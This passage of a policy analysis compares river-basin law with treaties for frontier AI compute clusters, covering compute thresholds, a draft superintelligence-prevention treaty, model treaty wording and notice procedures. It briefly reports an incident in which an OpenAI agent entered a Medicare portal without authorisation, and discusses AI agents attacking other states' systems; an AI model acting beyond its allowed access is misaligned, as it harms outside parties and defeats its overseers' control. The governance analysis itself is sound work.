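Researchers disagree about how much the Chinese dams contribute to such droughts. In 2020, Alan Basist and Claude Williams used satellite data to estimate the river's natural flow and concluded that the dams had worsened the 2019 drought. The commission's secretariat attributed the drought mainly to poor rains, and Chinese researchers argued that reservoirs relieve droughts by releasing stored water in the dry season. In *Dam Thy Neighbor*, Fan (2025) cites research by Lei that found the Chinese dams can help or hurt downstream farming, depending on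 the climate, and a global study by Olmstead and Sigman that found no evidence that dams make downstream areas less resilient to drought.

Floods are just as hard to attribute. A reservoir can hold back a flood or cause one with a sudden release. Báo Mới says timely notice and coordinated operation have helped downstream states through major disasters. A downstream state needs the dam's operating records to separate the dam's effect from the weather's. If D's services failed, D would likewise need H's logs to tell a deliberate cut from a technical fault.

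### What dams cost the countries downstream

In a paper written for a 2026 economics conference, Fan studied whether 1,525 dams completed between 2001 and 2013 slowed economic growth downstream. She used the brightness of lights at night as a stand-in for economic activity. She measured a place's exposure as the share of its original river flow that comes from the dammed branch. For example, if 60 cubic metres a second pass the dam and a tributary brings the total to 80, the share below the tributary is 75%. If another tributary raises the total to 120, the share falls to 50%.

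This let her compare places that were in the same district but depended on a dam to different degrees. The sample had about 75,000 squares of land, each roughly 30 square kilometres, in 95 countries. Hydroelectric dams reduced the growth in night lights by about 2% on average and by 4% on irrigated farmland. For the same share of flow, her estimate of the damage was more than twice as large when the dam was in another country, although the margins of error overlap.

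Fan then looked at 106 pairs of upstream and downstream countries. She compared their economic size, UN votes, types of government and joint membership of 51 international organisations. Dams did clear damage across the border when the countries shared few organisations. When they shared 18 (the median) or more, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When she tested all four measures together, only shared membership still had a clear effect.

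The result gives some support for building institutions but does not prove that they prevent harm. Austria and the Netherlands share 26 of the organisations and the two Koreas share 10, but these pairs differ in many other ways. Fan allowed for how well each downstream country copes with drought and heavy rain, and separately tracked changes in relations over time. Both checks gave results in the same direction, though the second was less precise. Her count includes general bodies such as the World Bank, so it does not test whether a commission for one river, or for one cluster, would work. The data also end before Ethiopia filled its dam.

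### Comparing a river with a cluster

| Feature | Dammed river | Frontier cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of dependence | The slope of the land fixes it | Chip supply, money and contracts determine it, and it can change within years |
| Can the affected state build its own? | No, though it can reuse or desalinate water at a cost | Yes, if it can get chips, power and money |
| Does one user's share reduce another's? | Yes for irrigation; hydropower mostly changes the timing of the flow | Yes at any given moment, but new chips increase the total |
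| Can the resource move? | Only through expensive canals or pipelines | Inference can move to spare chips elsewhere; training is hard to move |
| Visibility | Gauges measure the flow and satellites estimate reservoir levels | Satellites show buildings and cooling but not what the chips are doing |
| Speed of harm | Usually weeks to years, though a sudden release can cause a flood | Minutes or hours for a cut-off or an attack; years for a halt in chip supply |

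D is better off than Egypt in some respects. Egypt already reuses 23.2 billion cubic metres of treated water a year, according to El Balad, and still cannot do without the Nile. D could in principle build a cluster or sign a contract with an operator in another country. This gives D some bargaining power but weakens its claim on H, because river law considers whether a state has a comparable alternative. A poor state with an unreliable grid may have no such alternative in practice.

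D is worse off than a downstream state when supply suddenly fails. A dam operator can store water in a wet year and release it in a dry one, but H cannot save unused computing time for D to use later. Instead of a rule on drought releases, the treaty would need a rule on who gets the working chips first when power or capacity runs short. D would also need warning before a planned cut-off and a backup for an unplanned one, because its hospitals could lose service within hours.

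### The supplier state above the host

Rivers often run through several states. Sudan, for example, is downstream of Ethiopia and upstream of Egypt. But no state controls the rain that feeds the Blue Nile, whereas S controls the chips that H needs. Gretzinger's *The Compute Bloc*, a self-published and openly speculative essay, therefore ranks the states that control chip production first, followed by states that host clusters, allies with reliable access, and states that buy AI services on terms set by others.

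Dams have suppliers too. Ethiopia financed turbines and electrical equipment with about $1 billion from a Chinese state bank, and Egypt campaigned to keep other foreign lenders away. But a turbine lasts for decades, so its supplier has little power over the dam once it is running. H, however, needs new chips from S every few years. If the cluster's operator is also based in S, S could stop the service without interfering with the chips.

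H could therefore promise D continued access in good faith and be unable to keep its word. A treaty between H and D would not bind S, because S would not be a party to it. Ethiopia gives the same reason for ignoring the 1959 agreement, in which Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile's water without Ethiopia, where most of it rises. H and D would make a similar mistake if they divided a cluster's capacity without S, which controls the chips. They could still usefully agree on notice and data, which H can provide by itself. Any guarantee of long-term capacity would need either S's signature or an exception for S's decisions, and the exception would remove much of the guarantee's value to D.

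Gretzinger goes too far in expecting the suppliers to be so few that they may never have to negotiate. Gretzinger also accepts that a large market such as the European Union can trade access to its consumers for access to compute. The supplier states control different steps of production, so they already need one another's cooperation. China agreed to share data on the Mekong although its neighbours had little power to make it do so, and S might similarly accept duties to give notice long before it accepts a duty to supply.

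### Trained models can be copied

A dam controls a river for as long as it stands, but H's control over a model may end when training does, because the trained model is a file that can be copied elsewhere. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in just over two hours. Sixteen H100s together have enough memory to run one copy, whereas H's cluster has 100,000.

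This could help D if H and the developer, which usually owns the model, both allowed it to hold a copy. D could then keep its hospitals' most important services running on a small cluster of its own, even if H shut the large one. Egypt has no equivalent, because a river cannot be copied. D would also need enough chips for its own demand, and sixteen would serve very few users at once.

Copying makes harm much harder to control. If someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, H cannot stop the copies even by switching off its whole cluster. River and pollution law mostly assume that the source can still reduce the damage, as the smelter at Trail could by smelting less ore. The best chance to prevent harm from a model comes before it is copied, when H can require tests before training ends and strong protection for the file afterwards. A duty that began only when D reported damage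 would often come too late.

Control of clusters would still matter after a model leaks. Running thousands of AI agents at once takes far more chips than running one, so a host could limit the scale of an attack even if it could not prevent one. A copied model also becomes outdated, and whoever holds it needs a large cluster to train a successor. The argument for regulating clusters is therefore strongest for new frontier models and large-scale use, and weakest for dangerous tasks that a few chips can do with a model already in circulation.

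### Oil and nuclear material

Oil is a better comparison for trade and dependence on companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the Western oil companies that obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century with companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments. The oil contracts weakened governments' control over their own territory, and H could make the same mistake in its contract with an operator. One important difference, which Yew and colleagues acknowledge, is that the oil companies came for a resource the host already had, while AI companies claim to bring one. Oil importers can also stockpile oil. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold at least 90 days' worth of net imports, but D can stockpile only chips, which age and need power.

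Nuclear material is a more useful comparison for catastrophic misuse. Like advanced chips, it comes from a few difficult industrial processes, and supplier states can make inspection a condition of sale. But inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. Nobody can name a similar number of chips, because better software keeps reducing the computing needed for a given result. Most large clusters also do ordinary commercial work, and what they produce, unlike plutonium, can be sent over the internet.

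River agreements are the best starting point for H and D because they deal with both harm and continued supply, though they are a poor source of exact rules. The comparison with oil offers little guidance on harm done by a running facility, and nuclear controls give little protection to a hospital that needs continued service.

### Which river rules carry over

The rules on notice, consultation and data exchange carry over best, because a state with a cluster, like a state with a dam, knows things about its facility that another state needs to know. The Mekong countries' experience suggests asking for operating plans as well as meter readings. A joint commission is also worth copying, since the Nile states still lack a common set of facts about one dam.

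For equitable use to apply to clusters, the treaty would have to create D's right to a share, because customary law does not. The factors that river law weighs could then help decide whose services come first in a shortage. The treaty should define the right as a share of capacity or a guaranteed level of service, because a fixed number of chips would quickly lose value as clusters grow. The no-harm rule would also need to cover digital damage and to apply earlier, before a model can leave the cluster.

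Claims based on geography or long use do not carry over to computing clusters. Egypt can point to thousands of years of dependence on the Nile, while D's hospitals may have used H's cluster for two years. A map can show which states should take part in a treaty on a river basin, but not in one on a cluster, because S may be on another continent and the next state to depend on the cluster may not yet have bought any service from it.

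## Deciding which clusters and which acts the treaty covers

Drafters of a treaty for H, S and D must first choose a trigger, the measurement or event that brings a cluster under the treaty, and then list the acts that carry duties. Both choices depend on the treaty's aim. For example, a treaty to prevent dangerous new models has to cover training, but a treaty to protect D's hospitals has to cover a cluster even if it never trains a model.

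### Choosing a trigger

Existing thresholds mostly use total training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026). Training-compute thresholds cover large new models wherever a company trains them, but not clusters that only run models.

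A compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep catching equally capable models, a threshold would have to fall tenfold in about two years at the low end of that range, and in under seven months at the high end.

A second option is the rate at which a cluster can calculate, in FLOP/s. H knows this figure before the cluster starts work, and it applies whether the chips train models or run them. H100-equivalents are a more convenient unit for the same rate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second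 at 16-bit precision.

A trigger based on computing rate misses a company that spreads its chips over many small sites. The Institute's draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. A fixed trigger also covers a growing number of ordinary facilities as chips improve. A trigger of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered only the largest site in September 2024, but the largest site is now about 12 times that size.

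Electrical power is easier to observe from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW. But smelters and paper mills also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A power threshold would also cover clusters with inefficient chips first. A threshold of 160 MW would cover Huawei's site at Horinger but not H's cluster, which has more computing power and uses less electricity. As chips become more efficient, a fixed threshold would exempt clusters with more and more computing power. High power use is therefore a good reason to ask what a building contains, but the treaty should not use it to define which clusters are covered.

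The remaining option, a demonstrated effect on another state, comes from river and pollution law. It could cover even a small cluster if D's hospitals relied on it, and it would not become outdated as chips improved. However, D could usually prove harm only after it happened, and H could not tell in advance whether it had any duties. D could partly solve this by registering the services it depends on before anything goes wrong.

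### What a training threshold means for H's cluster

Each of H's 100,000 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic assumption is that they achieve 40% of this:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Dividing a threshold by this rate gives the time the cluster needs to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give figures. The thresholds in the table come from those four and from the two laws. The Institute's draft sets the lowest threshold for a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, would ban it above 10²⁷.

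| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | Time on H's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Start of monitoring in the Institute's draft | About 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the Institute's draft | About 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act; ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked US order | About 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | About 9½ months |

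In 90 days, the cluster performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for one run at three times the revoked US threshold or 31 runs at the EU threshold.

If H had to notify D only when a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, D would hear nothing until the third day. The duty should depend on the compute a developer plans to use, so that notice comes before the run starts. A developer could also stop on day 28 to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP and continue later under another name, so the treaty should add up all the training that goes into one model. The treaty must also specify how to count operations, because an H100 performs about twice as many per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and a run could then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks instead of 29 days. The Institute's draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counts them in the format used, whichever total is higher.

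Limiting a cluster's computing speed can make a ban on large runs harder to break. *A Narrow Path* would cap a cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the peak speed of H's cluster. Even running constantly at that limit, a cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give other states time to notice.

### Why running a model needs its own rule

H's cluster would have a training total of zero whether it spent those 90 days answering requests from D's hospitals or running agents that broke into D's banks. Ansari finds that the thresholds in both laws in the table, and in the emerging British rules for frontier AI, do not deal with inference.

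Inference can also replace some training. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers once might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough computing at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a developer could stay well below the EU's threshold.

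*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, but calls it imperfect. The measure would work poorly in a treaty because the parties would have to agree on the weights, and nobody knows when a model is trained how heavily people will use it.

A rule for inference could instead apply to every cluster above a certain size, whatever it is used for. It would cover large-scale use, such as serving a country's hospitals or running thousands of agents, but not every copy of a dangerous model. Covering every copy would mean monitoring very small clusters too, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

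### Choosing the acts

The treaty should cover building or expanding a cluster because this gives D the earliest warning, while D still has some influence over the terms. It should also cover starting a large training run, since H can still set conditions at that point, before there is a finished model to copy.

Deployment is harder to define. Most harm to outsiders would happen at this stage, but companies update their models so often that notice of every change would overwhelm D. The treaty could cover only the first release of a model above the training threshold and the first time its developer lets it act on outside computer systems, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal.

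For D's hospitals, the most important act is cutting off users. The definition has to include partial cuts, since a service that runs at a tenth of its normal speed may be useless in an emergency. It should also cover a decision by S to withhold replacement chips.

The last act is a transfer of control. H might promise D continued service and then allow the operator to sell the site or rent nearly all of it to one customer. The treaty should cover a change of owner, operator or main user. In each case, it should apply both to a government's own decisions and to those of private companies the government has the power to regulate.

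### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed published draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction and want a halt that could last for decades. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded that limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

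A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It could use only approved techniques and would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. H's cluster is 6,250 times that size. Within 120 days, each state would have to gather all such clusters into declared facilities and register their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Controls on new chips would begin at the factory, and inspectors would monitor how the chips in declared clusters were used.

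Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that small would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

A limit on compute would achieve little if better algorithms kept reducing the amount needed, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The line between restricted and unrestricted research is uncertain, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how to check such limits, takes no position on where it should be.

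The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A technical body would run it day to day, and its director could change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. Other states could suggest amendments, but the Council could adopt its own without their consent. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. The draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort to stop a superintelligence project, even in a state that never joined.

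A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same thresholds but different institutions. Each party would have one vote in a general conference, and the parties would elect ten of the 15 council members. The other five seats would be reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. D would have more say in this version. Its authors admit that they are not well versed in international law.

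The idea of a compute cap is older than either version. In 2023–24, campaigners circulated a short draft treaty, which no state adopted. It would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹, with a review at least once a year. The draft counted 32-bit operations, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the Institute's.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse its controls, although Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They see no political will for the full agreement and sketch a way to adopt it in stages. They believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, partly because models in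 August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much simply by being run. Drafters today would have to reassess whether it would be sufficient.

### How the aim changes the scope

Because the Institute wants to prevent even one superintelligence, its draft needs very low thresholds, nearly universal membership and a credible threat of force. A treaty for early warning needs much less, because D would still benefit from the other hosts' notices if one host stayed out, and a threshold that covered a harmless run would only create some paperwork for its developer.

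The Institute's draft does little for fair access, which is another separate aim. D's hospitals could keep using existing models, but they might wait decades for better ones. Operators would have to switch off any cluster whose activity the technical body could not verify, and this clause makes no exception for essential services. States outside the agreement could not buy chips, although they might still be able to rent them remotely.

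A treaty for H, S and D could borrow the draft's definitions and its register of clusters, but it would also need rules on cutting off users, which the draft lacks. It would not need the draft's ban on training or its limits on research unless the parties also wanted to stop superintelligence.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Compute is an imperfect guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot address unknown ways of failing, whereas compute is measurable and allows governments to act early.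 Both groups' arguments justify using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but they do not show that a model below the threshold is safe.

Developers can also stay below a threshold by improving an existing model, which often takes less than 1% of the original compute, or by training a small model on a larger one's output. The Institute's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training only partly prevents this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so further training with 1% of that compute would use only half the limit, and the developer could go ahead with approval.

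The most serious objection is that thresholds have to keep falling as algorithms improve, and lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but detection becomes much harder below that size. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem in a pause between two rival powers. If their stock of chips keeps growing, a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

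The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but the result supports revising the thresholds often. The Institute would restrict research to slow the thresholds' decline. A treaty limited to warning and access could tolerate missing some models if the parties could change its thresholds quickly.

### Model wording

The European Commission can update the EU's FLOP threshold without a full parliamentary vote, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly makes technical changes easier to adopt than amendments. The illustrative wording below follows this approach. No state has tried it, and the figures in square brackets are for negotiation.

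> Article 1: Scope
>
> 1. This Treaty applies to:
>
> (a) every cluster in the territory of a Party with a peak performance of at least [60,000] H100-equivalents, counting together all AI chips that share a site and an operator or work on the same job;
>
> (b) every training run under the jurisdiction of a Party that will bring the total compute used to train a model above [10²⁶] FLOP, including any earlier training;
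>
> (c) every other cluster in the territory of a Party that supports an essential service in another Party, once the joint commission has entered that service in its register.
>
> 2. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The Parties shall count FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever gives the higher total.
>
> 3. The duties in this Treaty apply to:
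>
> (a) building or expanding a covered cluster;
>
> (b) starting a covered training run;
>
> (c) releasing the resulting model for the first time, or first allowing it to act on outside computer systems;
>
> (d) stopping or reducing service to users in another Party, or withholding chips, parts or software that a covered cluster needs;
>
> (e) transferring the ownership or operation of a covered cluster, or the use of more than [a quarter] of its capacity.
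>
> 4. Each Party shall observe these duties in its own decisions and shall require companies under its jurisdiction to do the same.
>
> Article 2: Revision
>
> 1. The joint commission shall review the figures in Article 1 every six months and publish its reasons for keeping or changing them.
>
> 2. Each year, the figure in Article 1(1)(a) shall become one-twentieth of the performance of the largest cluster known to the commission, unless the commission decides otherwise.
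>
> 3. The commission may change the figure in Article 1(1)(b) by a two-thirds majority that includes at least one host Party and one affected Party. The change takes effect after 60 days.
>
> 4. If delay would expose a Party to serious harm, the head of the commission's technical staff may lower either figure at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless the commission confirms it.
>
> 5. The commission may not remove a service from the register without the consent of the Party that depends on it.
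>
> 6. Any change to the acts in Article 1(3) requires the consent of every Party.

The figure of 60,000 H100-equivalents is one-twentieth of the estimated size of Colossus 2, and it would cover H's cluster today. If the record cluster size keeps doubling every seven months, one-twentieth of it will exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents in about five months, and H's cluster would lose coverage under paragraph 1(a) at the next annual adjustment. D's hospitals would still depend on H's cluster as much as before, so D needs the register. The training threshold does not rise automatically, because a model does not become safer when others grow larger.

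S is likely to resist the wording in paragraph 3(d) on withholding chips. Without it, H and D could still agree on the rest, but the treaty would not cover a decision to withhold chips, which could slowly put H's cluster out of use.

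## Drafting duties of notice, consultation and continued access

D will often complain that it heard about the acts in Article 1(3) too late. River law handles this with fixed periods for notice, reply and talks. Those periods are too long for AI clusters, but drafters can keep the sequence. River law offers less on cut-offs. For a duty covering those, drafters must draw on guaranteed water releases and on what happened to customers who lost a service.

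### The procedure for planned works

Articles 11 to 19 of the UN Watercourses Convention set out the standard procedure. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997). If an upstream state plans works that may have a "significant adverse effect" on another state, it must notify that state before starting or permitting them, and send the technical data it has, including any environmental impact assessment. The notified state then has six months to reply, and another six if it finds the evaluation especially difficult. During this time, the works cannot go ahead without the notified state's consent.

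If the notified state stays silent, the works may proceed. *Article 13*, from the UN Watercourses Convention website, explains that a late reply cannot stop them. The delay may also reduce any compensation the state later claims. A state that objects must document why the works would be inequitable or harmful. The two sides must then consult in good faith, and the objecting state can ask for a further six-month standstill. After that, the upstream state may build, though it remains bound by equitable use and the no-harm rule.

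A downstream state that has received no notice can still demand the procedure if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a neighbour is planning harmful works. A neighbour that refuses must give documented reasons. If works are "of the utmost urgency" to protect public health, public safety or equally important interests, a state can start them at once, but it must formally declare the urgency, send its data and consult on request.

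Article 31 lets a state withhold data vital to its defence or security, provided it shares as much as it can. H could claim that almost all data about a frontier cluster is vital in this sense. A compute treaty should therefore list a few facts that no state may withhold, such as the cluster's location, size, operator and starting date.

### Lake Lanoux

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows down the River Carol into Spain. Before crossing the border, the river feeds a canal that belongs to the Spanish town of Puigcerda. In 1950, the power company Électricité de France applied to divert the water towards the Ariège, on the Atlantic side of the mountains, to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the water to the Carol above the canal. Spain claimed that an 1866 treaty required France to obtain Spain's agreement.

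*Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) rejected the claim that France needed Spain's agreement before carrying out works on French territory. Such a duty would have given Spain a veto, and the arbitral tribunal would have accepted that limit on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. It did hold that France had to consult in good faith, and that taking note of complaints was not enough. France had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, even one that no legal right protected, and satisfy it as far as its own interests allowed. France could then choose its own plan. The tribunal's examples of bad faith include breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

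France passed this test because its offers had improved. It first offered compensation, then the return of part of the water, and by 1954 the return of all of it. In 1955 it guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic metres. In 1956 it offered to time the releases to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for exceptionally dry years, but Spain refused to discuss any plan that diverted the lake. After the award, the two governments included the return of the water in the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, whose first article requires Électricité de France to deliver it.

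Spain also feared becoming dependent on France for its water. Criddle and Fox-Decent read the tribunal as dismissing this fear on the facts, because France could not have shut off the Carol without injuring its own interests. The award also finds no rule against a state putting itself in a position where it could seriously injure a neighbour by breaking its promises. D therefore cannot block H's cluster merely because D's hospitals would depend on it. D has less protection from the facts than Spain had, since H can close D's accounts and leave H's own hospitals connected.

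### Pulp Mills

The 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay, at issue in the Pulp Mills case between Argentina and Uruguay, set out a detailed procedure for notice and consultation. A state planning works must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage. If it might, or if the commission cannot decide, the other state has 180 days to reply, and the commission can extend this period. If that state objects, the two states have another 180 days for talks. Uruguay nevertheless issued environmental permits for two mills, in 2003 and 2005, without giving the commission the information it had repeatedly requested.

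In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay broke its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay should have informed the joint river commission before granting the first environmental permit. Information from the companies was not enough, because the duty to inform was Uruguay's. Uruguay could not authorise even preparatory work on the sites during the talks. After the talks failed, it could build at its own risk.

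The judges found the procedural breach by 13 votes to one. They found by 11 votes to three that Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties, such as the duty to prevent pollution. Argentina's only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongfully, as the court refused to order the finished mill's removal or any compensation. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the distinction between the two kinds of duty as artificial because it ruled out any other remedy.

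Their criticism matters to drafters because, under the same rules, H could skip the notice, finish its cluster and face little consequence beyond losing a court case. A compute treaty should attach a consequence to the missed notice itself, for instance a duty to stop work until the other parties have had the full time allowed to reply.

### What the river periods would mean for H

Suppose H's operator wants to triple its cluster to 300,000 chips, and H notifies D on 1 January 2027. Under the Convention, D could study the plan until the end of June and then extend its reply period to the end of December. If D then objected and asked for a standstill, the operator could not start before July 2028, so the longest delay is 18 months. If H first denied that it owed D any notice, that dispute could add another six months.

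A company can build a large cluster in a year or two, so the wait before construction could last as long as the construction itself. If the record cluster size keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold during an 18-month wait. A project as large as the world's largest cluster when notice was given would be about a sixth of the record size by the time work began.

The periods fit models even less well. A 90-day training run would finish halfway through D's first reply period. Stanford's AI Index counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025, and at that rate nearly 90 would appear during an 18-month wait. Few developers or host governments would accept such a procedure, and those that did would have a strong reason to use the urgency exception.

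### A shorter procedure

The Convention allows states to agree on other periods. The last column below is an illustrative proposal for building or expanding a cluster, and no state has tried it.

| Stage | UN Watercourses Convention | River Uruguay treaty | Proposal for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | None | 30 days | None |
| Time to reply | 6 months | 180 days | 30 days |
| Extension | 6 months | Set by the commission | 15 days |
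| Talks, with work on hold | 6 months | 180 days | 30 days |
| Longest delay | 18 months | 390 days, plus any extension | 75 days |

H should give notice before it grants the first permit, as the court required of Uruguay, or before the operator places a binding order for chips, whichever comes first. Once the operator has paid for the chips, it will resist any change to the plan.

Training runs need shorter periods. A developer could give notice 30 days before a run, with ten days for D to reply and ten for talks, so the process would not delay the run if the developer gave notice on time. For the first release of a model, companies may tolerate no more than seven days for each stage.

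The main drawback is that D would have less time to assess the project. A small ministry may not be able to judge a 300,000-chip project in 30 days, and a 15-day extension is a poor substitute for the six extra months that the Convention gives states that have special difficulty evaluating a plan. Outside experts and the public would also have less time to respond, and talks would more often end with the plan unchanged. A standard form listing the data H must send would help D work faster. D should also have the right to reopen talks after the cluster has run for six months, when H would have operating data instead of forecasts.

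H would lose some secrecy because it would have to tell other governments what its companies are planning. The treaty could restrict the details to named officials, but H may still hesitate to wait 75 days while a rival outside the treaty goes ahead. The treaty should let H act at once to stop a dangerous model or repair a security flaw. It should not treat fear of falling behind as urgent, because an exception for competition would cover nearly every project.

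### Emergencies

Notice of an emergency needs no reply period. Article 28 of the Convention defines an emergency as a sudden event, such as an industrial accident, that causes serious harm or poses an imminent threat of it. The state where it starts must notify other potentially affected states "without delay and by the most expeditious means available" and work with them to take all practicable measures to limit the damage. The duty to notify extends to affected states that do not share the river, which is useful for an AI treaty because an attack launched from H's cluster could reach almost any country.

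Article 28 assumes that the government knows about the accident. In the Medicare case, a prompt reporting rule with a named contact point would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI took to report the intrusion, but not the 54 days it took to discover it. The harm was also probably too minor to meet the article's definition. A compute treaty should therefore require notice whenever an AI agent enters a foreign computer system without authorisation, even if no one has yet shown serious harm.

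### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The nearest real attempt at a notice arrangement is between the US and China, the two largest AI powers. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the proposal as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted.

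Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel was still not operating in mid-November, and VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent expected further talks that month on how the two governments would warn each other.

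Even with a working channel, governments would have little to share unless companies told them what had happened. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some US states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The White House's accord with AI companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to notify a regulator.

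China has the opposite weakness. Its government has wide powers over companies, but several agencies share the oversight and some lack technical staff. Many of the most expert people work at private institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. Lee and Hedlin want both countries to reform their systems so that the channel is more likely to work.

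A state notified of an AI incident would need to know at least which model was involved, where it was running, when the incident began, which outside systems the model had reached and whether it had stopped. It would also need to know whether anyone had copied the model, because switching off the cluster would then not end the danger. The notifying state should send its first report even if it doesn't yet have all of these answers.

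The channel would do little for D. It connects only two governments, and an incident that disabled D's hospitals might not count as a national security event for either of them. A decision by S to stop supplying chips would need separate notice because it is not an AI incident.

### How customers have lost service

In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49%. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara because of the EU sanctions, although neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for, without notice or consultation. Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month.

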